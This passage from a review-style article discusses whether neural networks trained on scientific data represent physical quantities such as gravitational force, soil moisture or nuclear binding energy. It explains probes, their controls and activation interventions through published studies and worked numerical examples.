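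The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 at a time. The site then randomly changed the networks behind the chosen pictures, and nobody was aiming for a skull. Kumar and colleagues made the second skull by giving the same architecture random weights and training it to copy the first skull's 256 × 256 pixels with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm. After 100,000 steps, the two pictures were practically identical.

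The two networks' hidden units did not match. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's hidden units show a patchwork of irregular patterns, and the skull becomes symmetric only at the output, after 12 layers.

In the bred network, changing a single weight sometimes opens the skull's mouth or closes one eye, and the picture remains a skull. Changing a single weight in the trained network distorts the picture in ways that have no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the bred network's organisation unified and factored, because it encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features apart, and they call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. They found similar results with networks that draw a butterfly and an apple.

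The trained network might be just as orderly as the bred one in combinations of units rather than single units, like the network that stores mass plus charge and mass minus charge. Kumar and colleagues tested this by plotting the combinations that vary most, which looked only slightly more organised. They also changed weights in random combinations, and the bred network's skull image still varied sensibly while the trained network's did not. Networks made only of ReLU units were also disorganised.

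This is good evidence that very different computations can produce the same outputs in practice, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in science. Each network draws a single picture, and the judgement that one is more orderly rests mostly on looking at images. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether particular quantities could be decoded. They also stress that their results come from training on one fixed objective, and that other uses of SGD might do better.

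#### A measurable difference

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) found a way to measure the difference through behaviour. Networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lehman and Stanley started with networks that output |x|, the absolute value of a number. They built some by hand so that a single weight sets the slope on both sides of zero, and trained others from scratch.

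They then trained each network further, using only positive inputs, first towards a different slope and then back to the original. After many rounds, they measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built networks forgot much less, and so did Picbreeder networks in a similar test with images. Training new networks to copy the orderly hidden activations also reduced forgetting, which suggests that the internal organisation was responsible.

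The hand-built networks lost their advantage if the new slope was too far from the old one. Lehman and Stanley also point out that more than one orderly solution usually fits the data. Between −1 and 1, |x| is identical to one section of a repeating triangular wave. A network could encode either function in a perfectly unified way, and only inputs outside that range would reveal which one it had encoded.

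Researchers can also train networks for this kind of organisation directly. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes an extra training objective meant to produce unified, factored representations. Networks that learn modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new problems. Combined with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the extra objective cut the number of training steps needed to solve new problems more than tenfold. However, faster learning is only indirect evidence about the hidden layers.

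### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In the best-known test involving a physical law, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. The 109-million-parameter model learned to predict each planet's next position, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems.

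Newton's laws generated these orbits, so by the second premise the model should have learned Newtonian mechanics. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that if it had, it should learn other Newtonian quantities from a few examples. They trained separate copies of the model on 100 small data sets, one per copy, whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then tested how the copies generalized to new cases. The copies often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

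The researchers also trained the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. With a larger data set of 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to the true law. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a check, they gave a very simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same procedure recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

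The difficulty of inferring a planet's mass from its orbit, which is almost the same for a light planet and a heavier one around the same star, can't fully explain the result. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces for each planet, so its mass didn't matter. In the larger test, the training data included two known forces from every system they tested the model on, leaving only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and its predictions led to another wrong formula.

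A more serious limitation is that these tests measure what the model learns from further training and do not examine its hidden layers. The original model could have represented the force in a form that the extra training did not use. The study is therefore strong evidence that accurate predictions do not imply a usable representation of Newton's laws, but weaker evidence that force was absent from the hidden activations.

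The same study suggests how a model can predict well without representing the obvious quantity, which in the board game Othello would be the positions of the pieces. Networks trained on Othello moves pick a legal move more than 99% of the time, but this training rewards them only for distinctions that affect which moves are legal. When Vafa and colleagues trained such networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the real board.

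### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from particular design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began training with an unrelated random code for every bin, so it had to learn from data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned this only roughly. The best linear probe recovered the coordinates from the codes with an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a few blurred clouds. A model that represents positions imprecisely will have trouble working out distances, and therefore gravitational forces.

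In simpler experiments with sine waves, the learned positions were less accurate with more bins and more accurate with more data. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula under which ten times as many bins would need about 14 times as much data to keep the same accuracy.

The researchers then trained new models that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with random noise added during training to stop errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the model could use. Under Newton's laws, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one, since they give the planet's location and approximate velocity. The researchers trained linear probes for the force and for the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse, which Johannes Kepler used to describe orbits before Newton.

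| Past positions available | R² of the best probe for force | R² of the best probe for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A model given two positions encodes the force almost exactly. One given 100 positions encodes the ellipse almost exactly, which suggests that it fits a curve to the past orbit and continues it. Liu and colleagues call the first model Newtonian and the second Keplerian.

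This reply supports the idea that an ordinary network can learn something like Newton's laws, but it casts doubt on the second premise. Both kinds of model predicted the same orbits, and the 100-position models did so more accurately. Anyone who took a closer match with Newtonian orbits as a sign that a model uses Newtonian mechanics internally would have picked the wrong model.

The R² of 0.9 for force in the 100-position model is also less impressive than it sounds, because any model that predicts the next position well will contain a lot of information about the force. Over a short time step, the force is roughly proportional to how far the planet's next position departs from a straight line through its last two positions. The difference between 0.9 and 0.999 is more informative than either number alone.

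Liu and colleagues used probes and did not repeat the tests with new tasks, so it is unclear whether their Newtonian model would learn the law of gravity from a few examples.

### Does training prefer simple solutions?

The natural defence of the second premise is that networks like the mixing one are possible but unlikely. A physical law is usually the simplest description of the data. If training favours simple solutions, or if the network is too small for complicated ones, it should end up performing the calculation in the law.

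Braun and colleagues' mathematics partly supports this defence. In the network that doubles a number, the two weights must multiply to 2. The sum of their squares is 5 if the weights are 2 and 1, but only 4 if both are √2. In the linear networks they studied, choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares fixes the hidden activations except for rotations and reflections. The similarities between activations then depend only on the training data, and a linear probe would work equally well after any rotation or reflection. Networks that must tolerate noise in their weights are similarly restricted.

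For the spring, however, the squared weights add up to the same total in the separating and mixing networks, and at every angle in between, so small weights don't distinguish these networks. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights would favour the separating network, whose first-layer weights add up to 2, compared with 2.83 for the mixing network. But that is only because the inputs are x and v. With suitably scaled versions of x + v and x − v as inputs, the same penalty would favour the mixing network, so what counts as simple depends on how the inputs are described.

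Whether matching outputs show what happens inside also depends on the training method. *Learning the identity* (2026) examines networks that learn to output their input unchanged. Many combinations of layers do this, including one in which all the weights are zero. Stochastic gradient descent consistently favoured particular solutions, but usually not the zero-weight one, even with a penalty on large weights. When the researchers wrote each weight matrix as the product of two matrices, which does not change what the network can compute, the weights did shrink to zero. Finding out which solutions training favours therefore requires studying the particular network.

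The easiest quantity for a network to compute isn't necessarily the one with the most physical meaning. Three stress quantities matched the aftershock network's outputs. The easiest to compute from the network's inputs was the sum of the absolute values of the stress-change components, which depends on the choice of coordinate axes.

### Does limited capacity help?

Severely limiting a network's capacity can make matching outputs much more informative about what happens inside. If all the information has to pass through one hidden number, as in Wetzel and colleagues' network for spacetime, that number must determine the output, so a perfect match means that the quantity is already present at that point. But the match doesn't show what the network computed earlier. Both spring networks are already as small as possible, because the spring's energy needs at least two squaring units, yet there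 are still infinitely many solutions.

Most networks are far from such capacity limits. Freeborn cites experiments in which large networks memorised random labels, yet networks of the same kind generalised well when the labels were real. They had enough capacity to memorise the real labels too, so limited capacity can't explain why they generalised. The aftershock network also had far more parameters than its task needed.

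### Scientific models that converge

Another defence comes from comparing many networks. If models with different designs and training data end up with similar hidden activations, the freedom in Braun and colleagues' theorem may matter little in practice. The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts this: as models improve, their representations should converge on a shared model of reality. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) lists three proposed reasons. Models that do many tasks need to capture more about the world, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. (Here it is large capacity that is supposed to help, the opposite of the argument from limited capacity.)

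*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from science. It compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a text string, and others take the 3D positions of its atoms. One way to compare two models is to find the molecules closest to a given molecule in each model's hidden activations, then check how far the two lists agree. The paper's main measure refines this method.

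Models that read text and models that receive atomic positions had more similar internal representations than language and vision models do. Among models of materials, those that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to the best model's. This makes it less likely that each accurate model has its own solution.

MACE-OFF, a model trained on small molecules, predicted their energies well, but its internal representations had little in common with those of the other accurate models. For materials like those in the training data, models trained on the same data were more alike than models with the same design, so some of the similarity may come from shared data instead of shared physics. For molecules very unlike the training data, nearly all the models became similar because they all lost important information, so similarity can also be a sign that models represent a molecule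 poorly.

The comparison also used only the last hidden layer. For models trained to predict energy, agreement is least surprising in this layer, because it determines their outputs and their outputs agree. This doesn't explain the agreement with text-based models that were never trained on energy, but the earlier layers could differ more.

#### How much similarity is real?

Similarity scores can be misleadingly high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some common measures rise with the number of hidden units even when two sets of activations are unrelated. Searching more pairs of layers for the best match also raises the score, for the same reason that testing 40 candidate quantities does. The researchers corrected for both effects by shuffling the pairing of inputs and measuring the scores that arose by chance. In the vision and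 language models they tested, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement disappeared, but agreement about which inputs were close neighbours remained.

This criticism applies less to Edamadaka and colleagues' result, because their main measure emphasises close neighbours and they did not search through layers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction can remove real convergence when applied to the best match across layers, so the question about overall arrangement is still open.

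#### Similar arrangement, different physics

Even when models' internal representations do converge, that does not by itself show that they encode the same physics. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on pairs of observations of the same objects in the sky. All 139 comparisons showed significant agreement, in at least one layer, about which objects were neighbours.

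They then tried to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. Linear probes trained and tested on images from the same survey had an average R² of 0.50. When they trained a probe on one survey and applied it to images of the same galaxies from another, R² was negative for every model, with a median of −1.43. A negative R² means guessing the average redshift every time would have been more accurate.

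The models arranged the galaxies similarly but encoded redshift differently for each survey. Similarly, two maps of a town can agree about which houses are neighbours while one has north at the top and the other has it on the left. Someone who assumed north was at the top of both would misread the second map, even though both contain the information.

Convergence also doesn't show which quantities the models share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the representations converge to. If researchers found a representation of kinetic energy in one model, convergence would be a reason to expect one in similar models, perhaps in a form that needs a new probe. But they would have to find it in the first model by examining its hidden layers.

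## Reading a quantity out of hidden layers

The simplest way to look for a quantity inside a network is to correlate it with each hidden unit's activation over many inputs. This applies the matching method to hidden units instead of the output. Hydrologists tried it early on with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a series of inputs in order and carry a set of numbers, the cell states, from each step to the next. In *NeuralHydrology* (2019), an LSTM that predicted river flow from the weather had a cell state that closely followed the amount of snow. *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020) reports similar matches with soil water and snowpack in simulated data.

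Checking units one at a time can miss a quantity that is spread over several units, as in the example of mass and charge. It can also find a unit that tracks a quantity without computing it. An LSTM has dozens of cell states, and a few will probably correlate with snow simply because both follow the seasons. In the stop-quark networks that Roxlo and Reece studied, one unit's normalized mutual information with the variable m_T2 was 0.31. Calculating m_T2 requires searching over every way to split the missing momentum between two invisible particles, yet a weighted sum of five inputs described the unit fairly well.

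### Linear probes

A linear probe uses the whole layer at once. If the layer's activations on some input are h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, the probe's estimate of the quantity is

ẑ = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b.

To train the probe, researchers keep the network's weights fixed, run it on inputs for which they know the true value z, and record the activations. They then choose the probe's weights w and constant b to minimize the sum of (z − ẑ)², often with a penalty on large weights. They measure R² or the correlation on inputs they didn't use to train the probe. Liu and colleagues used probes like this to find gravitational force in their orbit models.

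A probe can also be a small neural network with its own hidden layer. This lets it detect quantities that a linear probe would miss, but it may also learn to compute the quantity itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the original network represents that quantity.

### Why a good probe result can mean little

Suppose a layer computes its activations h from the input x by some function f, so h = f(x), and no two inputs give the same activations. Then f can be reversed, and x = f⁻¹(h). Any quantity that depends only on the input can be written as z = g(x), so

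z = g(f⁻¹(h)).

The quantity is therefore a function of the activations, and a probe flexible enough to learn this function will recover the quantity perfectly, given enough data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the same point about language models. The argument holds regardless of what the network learned, even if it was never trained.

For example, suppose a braking network receives a car's mass m in tonnes and speed v in metres per second, and its first hidden layer has two units, h₁ = m + v and h₂ = m + 2v. Then v = h₂ − h₁ and m = 2h₁ − h₂, so the kinetic energy is

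½(2h₁ − h₂)(h₂ − h₁)².

A 2-tonne car at 10 m/s gives the activations 12 and 22, from which the formula recovers the correct kinetic energy of 100 kJ. But this layer has only mixed the two inputs, and the probe does all the squaring and multiplying. An equally flexible probe could recover momentum from the same layer, or the mass times the cube root of the speed, a quantity physicists don't use.

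A hidden layer cannot have more mutual information with a quantity than the input does, so it can only discard information or change its form. When a quantity depends only on the inputs, finding it in a hidden layer is interesting mainly if the layer has made it easier to read than it was in the input.

Linear probes reduce this problem because they can't square or multiply their inputs. They don't remove it, because a weighted sum of the layer's nonlinear units can still approximate a square. For example, three units might compute ReLU(v), ReLU(v − 1) and ReLU(v − 2), where v is the speed. A linear probe with weights 1, 2 and 2 gives 0, 1, 4 and 9 for speeds of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and is never off by more than 0.25 in between. The probe approximates the square of the speed, although the units differ only in the speed at which they switch on. A wide layer with random weights contains many such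 units.

### Controls

Researchers use several comparisons to find out how much of a probe's success is due to the network.

#### The raw inputs

One baseline is the same kind of probe trained directly on the inputs. If a linear probe predicts kinetic energy from mass and speed as well as it does from the hidden layer, the network hasn't made kinetic energy any easier to read. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) also describes studies that train a model of unrestricted complexity to predict the property from the inputs. That model's accuracy is an upper bound on how well a probe could do, but it isn't a fair baseline for a linear probe.

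#### An untrained network

Comparing against a probe trained on the raw input doesn't account for the nonlinear functions of the input that any hidden layer computes, trained or not. To account for these, researchers also train the probe on a network with the same design but random weights. According to Belinkov, studies that did this found that a probe can decode a lot of information even from random networks. Training can therefore be credited only with how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the random one.

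#### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can memorize. Their probes used the list of numbers that ELMo, a language model, produces for each word in a sentence to predict which of 45 parts of speech the word was. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech, so every "cat" might count as an adverb. No language model has learned these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

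| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is no better than the linear one at the real task, but it can learn almost any labelling of the words, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

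Barez and colleagues reasonably take high selectivity as a sign that the layer encodes the property, but the property could still come straight from the input. If a layer just copies a car's speed from the input, a linear probe will recover the speed perfectly and do badly on random labels, so its selectivity will be high.

Low selectivity can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74% on random labels. This made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the other experiments suggested otherwise. Each word had a fixed random label, and the language model's activations contain the word's identity, so a probe may succeed at a control task by reading that identity.

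Physical data usually has no counterpart to words, so the control has to fit whatever shortcut a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives a good example. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer, which happens more often for states from early in the reasoning. A probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes, so in one control the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for another. A similar control for a snow probe could swap the snow depths for 10 January between years. A probe that detected only the season would do as well on the swapped depths as on the real ones.

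#### Simpler probes

Hewitt and Liang also tried to make large probes more selective. Smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights helped, as did training part-of-speech probes on less data. Dropout (randomly switching off units during training) was the most popular method, but it did not help consistently.

Belinkov cites an argument for using complex probes rather than simple ones, because the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a layer holds. This is correct, but the derivation above shows why the amount of information is often uninteresting. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise, which is to score a probe by the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. This number depends on both the probe's errors and its complexity.

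Sometimes the choice of probe makes no difference. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examined networks trained on tasks such as parity, which extends exclusive-or to more than two inputs. Probes for parity were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. In another experiment, a linear probe did poorly on some networks, and a probe with a hidden layer recovered nothing more from them.

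### Information that the task doesn't need

Even a probe that passes all these controls may detect information that is irrelevant to the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected about 70,000 sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both for tense using past- and present-tense sentences.

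For one typical design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time on the past-tense network and 82.9% on the ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. Much of this accuracy came from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers for each word, learned in earlier training on other text. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost the same for both networks.

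The researchers then built an artificial task in which the irrelevant information was pure noise. They trained a network to report whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at random into half the strings. A probe detected whether a string contained a c with accuracy far above chance. Reducing the number of hidden units made the probe less accurate, while the network did its own task as well as before.

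This fits with Braun and colleagues' proof that, in simpler networks, the hidden layer can keep information the task doesn't need. Training lowers the network's error, and discarding harmless information usually doesn't lower it further. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result from a probe can therefore be more meaningful than a positive one. If a good probe can't find a quantity in a layer, the network probably isn't relying on it there. When a probe does find the quantity, only an intervention can show whether the network uses it.

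### Soil water and snow in a river model

The largest hydrology study of this kind has a simple, well-designed probe but lacks two of the most useful controls. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022), in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, trained one LSTM to predict river flow in 669 catchments (the areas that drain into a river) in Great Britain. For each prediction, the network received a year of daily rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation, plus fixed facts about the catchment such as its soil and land cover. It received no data on soil moisture or snow depth.

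Lees and colleagues then trained linear probes on the LSTM's 64 cell states to predict snow depth and soil moisture at four depths, using one set of weights for all 669 catchments. The target values came from the ERA5-Land data set. For soil moisture, the median correlation across catchments was 0.85 in the top 7 cm, about 0.9 in the two layers below, and 0.77 in the deepest layer, which reaches down almost 3 metres.

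For snow, the median correlation was 0.84 across the 33 catchments that get a significant amount of it. The paper says that the probe therefore describes 84% of the variance in snow, but the correlation has to be squared first, which gives 71%. (A probe trained on all 669 catchments found no snow signal at all, because most of them hardly get any snow.)

The probes tracked changes in soil moisture much better than its overall level. In a catchment with unusually dry soil, the linear probe's estimates stayed near the British average. Correlation is unaffected by a constant error like this, so the figures overstate the probe's accuracy. A probe with two hidden layers estimated the levels more accurately, but it could have done so by identifying each catchment and outputting a memorized average. Training the probe to predict a random number assigned to each catchment would show how easy that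 is.

The study includes two controls. In one, the probe had to predict a catchment's soil moisture from a different catchment's cell states. In the other, the researchers shifted the data by 180 days. The correlations in this experiment differ slightly from the main results.

| Soil depth | Matching catchment and date | Another catchment | Shifted by 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 cm | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
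| 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 28–100 cm | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 100–289 cm | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Lees and colleagues conclude that the cell states contain information specific to the place and the time. The table supports this, but the correlations for the wrong catchment are surprisingly high. A correlation of 0.76 explains 58% of the variance, compared with 81% for 0.90. Much of what the probe reads must be seasons and weather that the whole country shares.

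The study reports no probe on the raw weather data or on an untrained LSTM, and both would be very informative. ERA5-Land's soil moisture comes from a physical model rather than measurements. The model calculates it from the weather, which the LSTM also receives. A weighted sum of the past few months' rain, with less weight on older rain, might therefore follow it quite well, and even an LSTM with random weights can carry fading traces of past inputs. Lees and colleagues also tested the probe on satellite-based estimates of soil moisture, which are more independent of the weather inputs. The median correlation was 0.64, which is respectable given that the satellite estimates and ERA5-Land have a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other.

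Lees and colleagues also argue that information about these stores of water must have helped the LSTM predict river flow, because it learned its internal states by reducing its prediction errors. Ravichander and colleagues' results undermine that inference. The conclusion is still plausible here, since wet soil does send more rain into rivers, and 64 numbers leave less room for irrelevant information than a large layer would. But these reasons come from hydrology and the size of the network, and the probe adds little support.

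### A spiral of protons and neutrons

Researchers can also look for structure in the activations before choosing a quantity. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons, Z, and the number of neutrons, N. The most important property is the binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. Physicists have had a fairly accurate formula for it since 1935. With A = Z + N, it is

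E = a₁A − a₂A^(2/3) − a₃(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a₄(N − Z)²/A + δ.

The volume term, a₁A, reflects the attraction between neighbouring particles. The next three terms subtract energy for particles at the surface, for the repulsion between protons, and for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The pairing term δ depends on whether Z and N are even or odd.

The network has a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, for each possible Z and N, and adjusts it during training. Kitouni and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to the embeddings. Along the top three directions, the embeddings formed a spiral ordered by proton or neutron number. Embeddings for even proton numbers were also separate from those for odd ones. A network trained on values from the formula instead of measurements produced a similar spiral.

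They then changed the shape of the spiral and ran the network again. Lengthening the spiral shifted all the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, much as the volume term does. Widening it sharpened the curves in the predictions, an effect they link to the term for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. They also compared the network's last hidden layer with known terms, and report that the concepts they extracted resemble the most important ones in nuclear theory.

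A probe alone would show very little, because every term in the formula depends only on Z and N. As long as different numbers have different embeddings, a flexible enough probe could recover any of the terms. The arrangement of the embeddings is more informative, because nothing makes the embeddings for 50 and 51 neutrons more alike than those for 50 and 120 before training. The network must have learned the order from the data.

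The spiral calls for more caution because principal component analysis can produce wave patterns from smooth data that contains no waves. Kitouni and colleagues answer that their patterns look different from these artifacts, and that the network retained most of its accuracy when they kept only a few of the top components. But they fitted their spiral to the part of the plot that looked most like one, which makes the fit less impressive.

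### Networks with a bottleneck

Some researchers avoid searching through a large layer by building a network with a very small one. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2020) describes such a network, called SciNet. An encoder compresses observations into a few numbers. A decoder receives only those numbers and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a certain time, and outputs an answer. An extra training objective encourages the numbers to be statistically independent.

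For a pendulum that gradually slows down, SciNet stored the frequency in one bottleneck unit and the damping in another, and left the rest at zero. In another test, it was given simulated measurements of qubits, the basic units of quantum computers. The error dropped as the bottleneck grew to two units for one qubit and six for a pair, which are the numbers of values needed to describe their states in quantum theory. When the measurements left out part of the state, the error stayed high however many units the bottleneck had. The researchers could learn this by counting units, without proposing a candidate quantity.

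In the best-known test, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for later weeks. Iten and colleagues allowed the values in the bottleneck to change only by a constant amount each week. After training, its two units held combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although all the data was from Earth's point of view.

The requirement of constant steps almost determines that the network will use angles seen from the Sun. The simulated orbits were circles, so these angles grow by the same amount every week, while Mars as seen from Earth speeds up, slows down and sometimes moves backwards. The requirement also explains why the units held combinations of the two angles, since the sum of two steadily growing angles grows steadily too.

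The spacetime network that Wetzel and colleagues built has an even tighter bottleneck, a single number. It is a Siamese network, in which both observations, x and x′, pass through the same subnetwork. The subnetwork computes a function f, and the output depends only on (f(x) − f(x′))². The network was right about 92% of the time on new pairs, and f matched the spacetime interval. When the researchers then trained the network on events that all had the same interval, its accuracy fell to 57%, barely better than guessing. This suggests that no other quantity could solve the task, although they point out that a network too weak to learn another quantity would fail in the same way.

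Everything the output depends on has to pass through a bottleneck, so there is much less doubt about whether the network uses the information there. A bottleneck also allows a fit in the opposite direction. A probe predicts the quantity from the activations, and it can succeed even if the layer encodes many other things. Wetzel and colleagues instead predicted the activation from a formula, and the fit was close, so the activation can encode little else.

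But a network with a bottleneck can still store quantities in a form physicists wouldn't choose, such as the sum and difference of mass and charge. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues proposed using several decoders, each answering a different kind of question, and training the network to send each decoder as few numbers as possible. If one decoder needs only the mass, storing the mass by itself lets the network send that decoder one number instead of two. In their tests, the network separated quantities that affect a single particle from those that affect how particles interact. All these demonstrations use small simulated systems whose physics was already known, and most networks that scientists rely on have no such bottleneck.

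### Decoding a weather forecast before it is finished

Weather models such as Google's GraphCast are much larger, but they already contain a decoder that researchers can use to read weather from hidden activations. An encoder first turns the current weather into lists of numbers at points around the globe, 512 numbers per point in GraphCast. A series of blocks then updates these numbers, each block adding a correction to what it receives, and the decoder turns the result into a forecast. However, the decoder works only on the output of the last block.

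Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, found a way to use it earlier. Feeding it the activations from earlier blocks directly gave impossible values, because the same number can mean different things at different depths. So for each depth i they trained a translator,

translated activations = Wᵢ × activations + bᵢ,

to imitate the activations after the last block. They then passed the translated activations to the model's own decoder, which produced complete weather maps. The idea comes from research on language models. The researchers applied it to GraphCast, which has 16 blocks, and to two models with different designs, Aurora (48 blocks) and ArchesWeather (32).

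The forecasts improved with almost every additional block in all three models. Early blocks made large, smooth corrections, and later ones added detail. In GraphCast, the corrections to one measure of air pressure typically spanned about 1,500 km at the start and 280 km at the end. The decoded maps also became more physically consistent. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, a relationship called geostrophic balance. In the maps, large-scale winds were close to this balance from the beginning, and smaller-scale winds moved towards it as the blocks added detail.

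Decoding GraphCast's activations from before the first block already gave a useful forecast. For most variables, its squared error was 30% to 70% of the error from assuming the weather would not change. Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder do part of the forecasting.

That conclusion may overstate the encoder's contribution. The translator at this depth learned to predict the model's final activations from its initial ones, so it is itself a simple forecasting model and could account for some of the skill. Any probe has this problem. Training translators for an encoder with random weights would show how serious it is.

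The change from one block to the next is better evidence. The translators at every depth in GraphCast have the same form, and each uses the same weights everywhere on the globe and works on one point at a time. A translator can't gather information from neighbouring points, so when the forecast improves after a block, the improvement probably comes from the block. The translators also have little opportunity to memorize, because each has about 263,000 adjustable numbers and the training data contained about 48 million lists of activations. Beylich and colleagues trained them to match the model's own activations rather than a quantity they hoped to find.

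A linear translator misses anything that an early block encodes in a form that isn't linearly related to the final activations. Beylich and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method doesn't connect what they decode to the model's weights. The method also turns all 512 numbers into weather maps at once, without showing which combinations of them represent a particular storm or front. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) uses similar translators to let researchers inspect individual directions in GraphCast's activations. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find directions with a physical meaning.

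## Changing hidden activations to test whether a quantity is used

A probe can detect a quantity that the network doesn't use, as Ravichander and colleagues found with tense, so showing that a network uses a quantity requires intervening on its hidden activations.

### Removing, scaling and swapping

The three usual interventions all start from a direction v in a layer, which is a list of weights, one per hidden unit, whose squares add up to 1. Multiplying each of the layer's activations h by its weight and adding the products gives p, the amount of v in h. Researchers change p, leave the part of h perpendicular to v unchanged, and run the rest of the network on the modified activations.

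- **Removal** sets the amount to zero, so h becomes h − pv. Many researchers set it to its average m instead, which gives h + (m − p)v.
- **Scaling** multiplies the amount by a factor c, which gives h + (c − 1)pv. In a variant called steering, researchers add a fixed amount α on every input, which gives h + αv.
- **Swapping** gives input A the amount that belongs to input B, so the activations for A become h + (p_B − p_A)v.

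Suppose a network that predicts braking distance has a layer of two units. The layer represents kinetic energy E, in kilojoules, along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and braking force F, in kilonewtons, along (−0.8, 0.6). The later layers divide E by F to get the distance in metres.

| | Mass and speed | E | F | Hidden activations | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 2 tonnes, 10 m/s | 100 | 10 | (52, 86) | 10 m |
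| Car B | 1 tonne, 20 m/s | 200 | 5 | (116, 163) | 40 m |
| Car A with B's kinetic energy | | 200 | 10 | (112, 166) | 20 m |

For car A, the amount along the first direction is 0.6 × 52 + 0.8 × 86 = 100, and for car B it is 200. The swap therefore adds 100 × (0.6, 0.8), or (60, 80), to car A's activations. The output should be 20 metres, which differs from the ordinary distance for either car. Copying car B's whole layer into car A would give 40 metres, but would show only that the layer affects the output.

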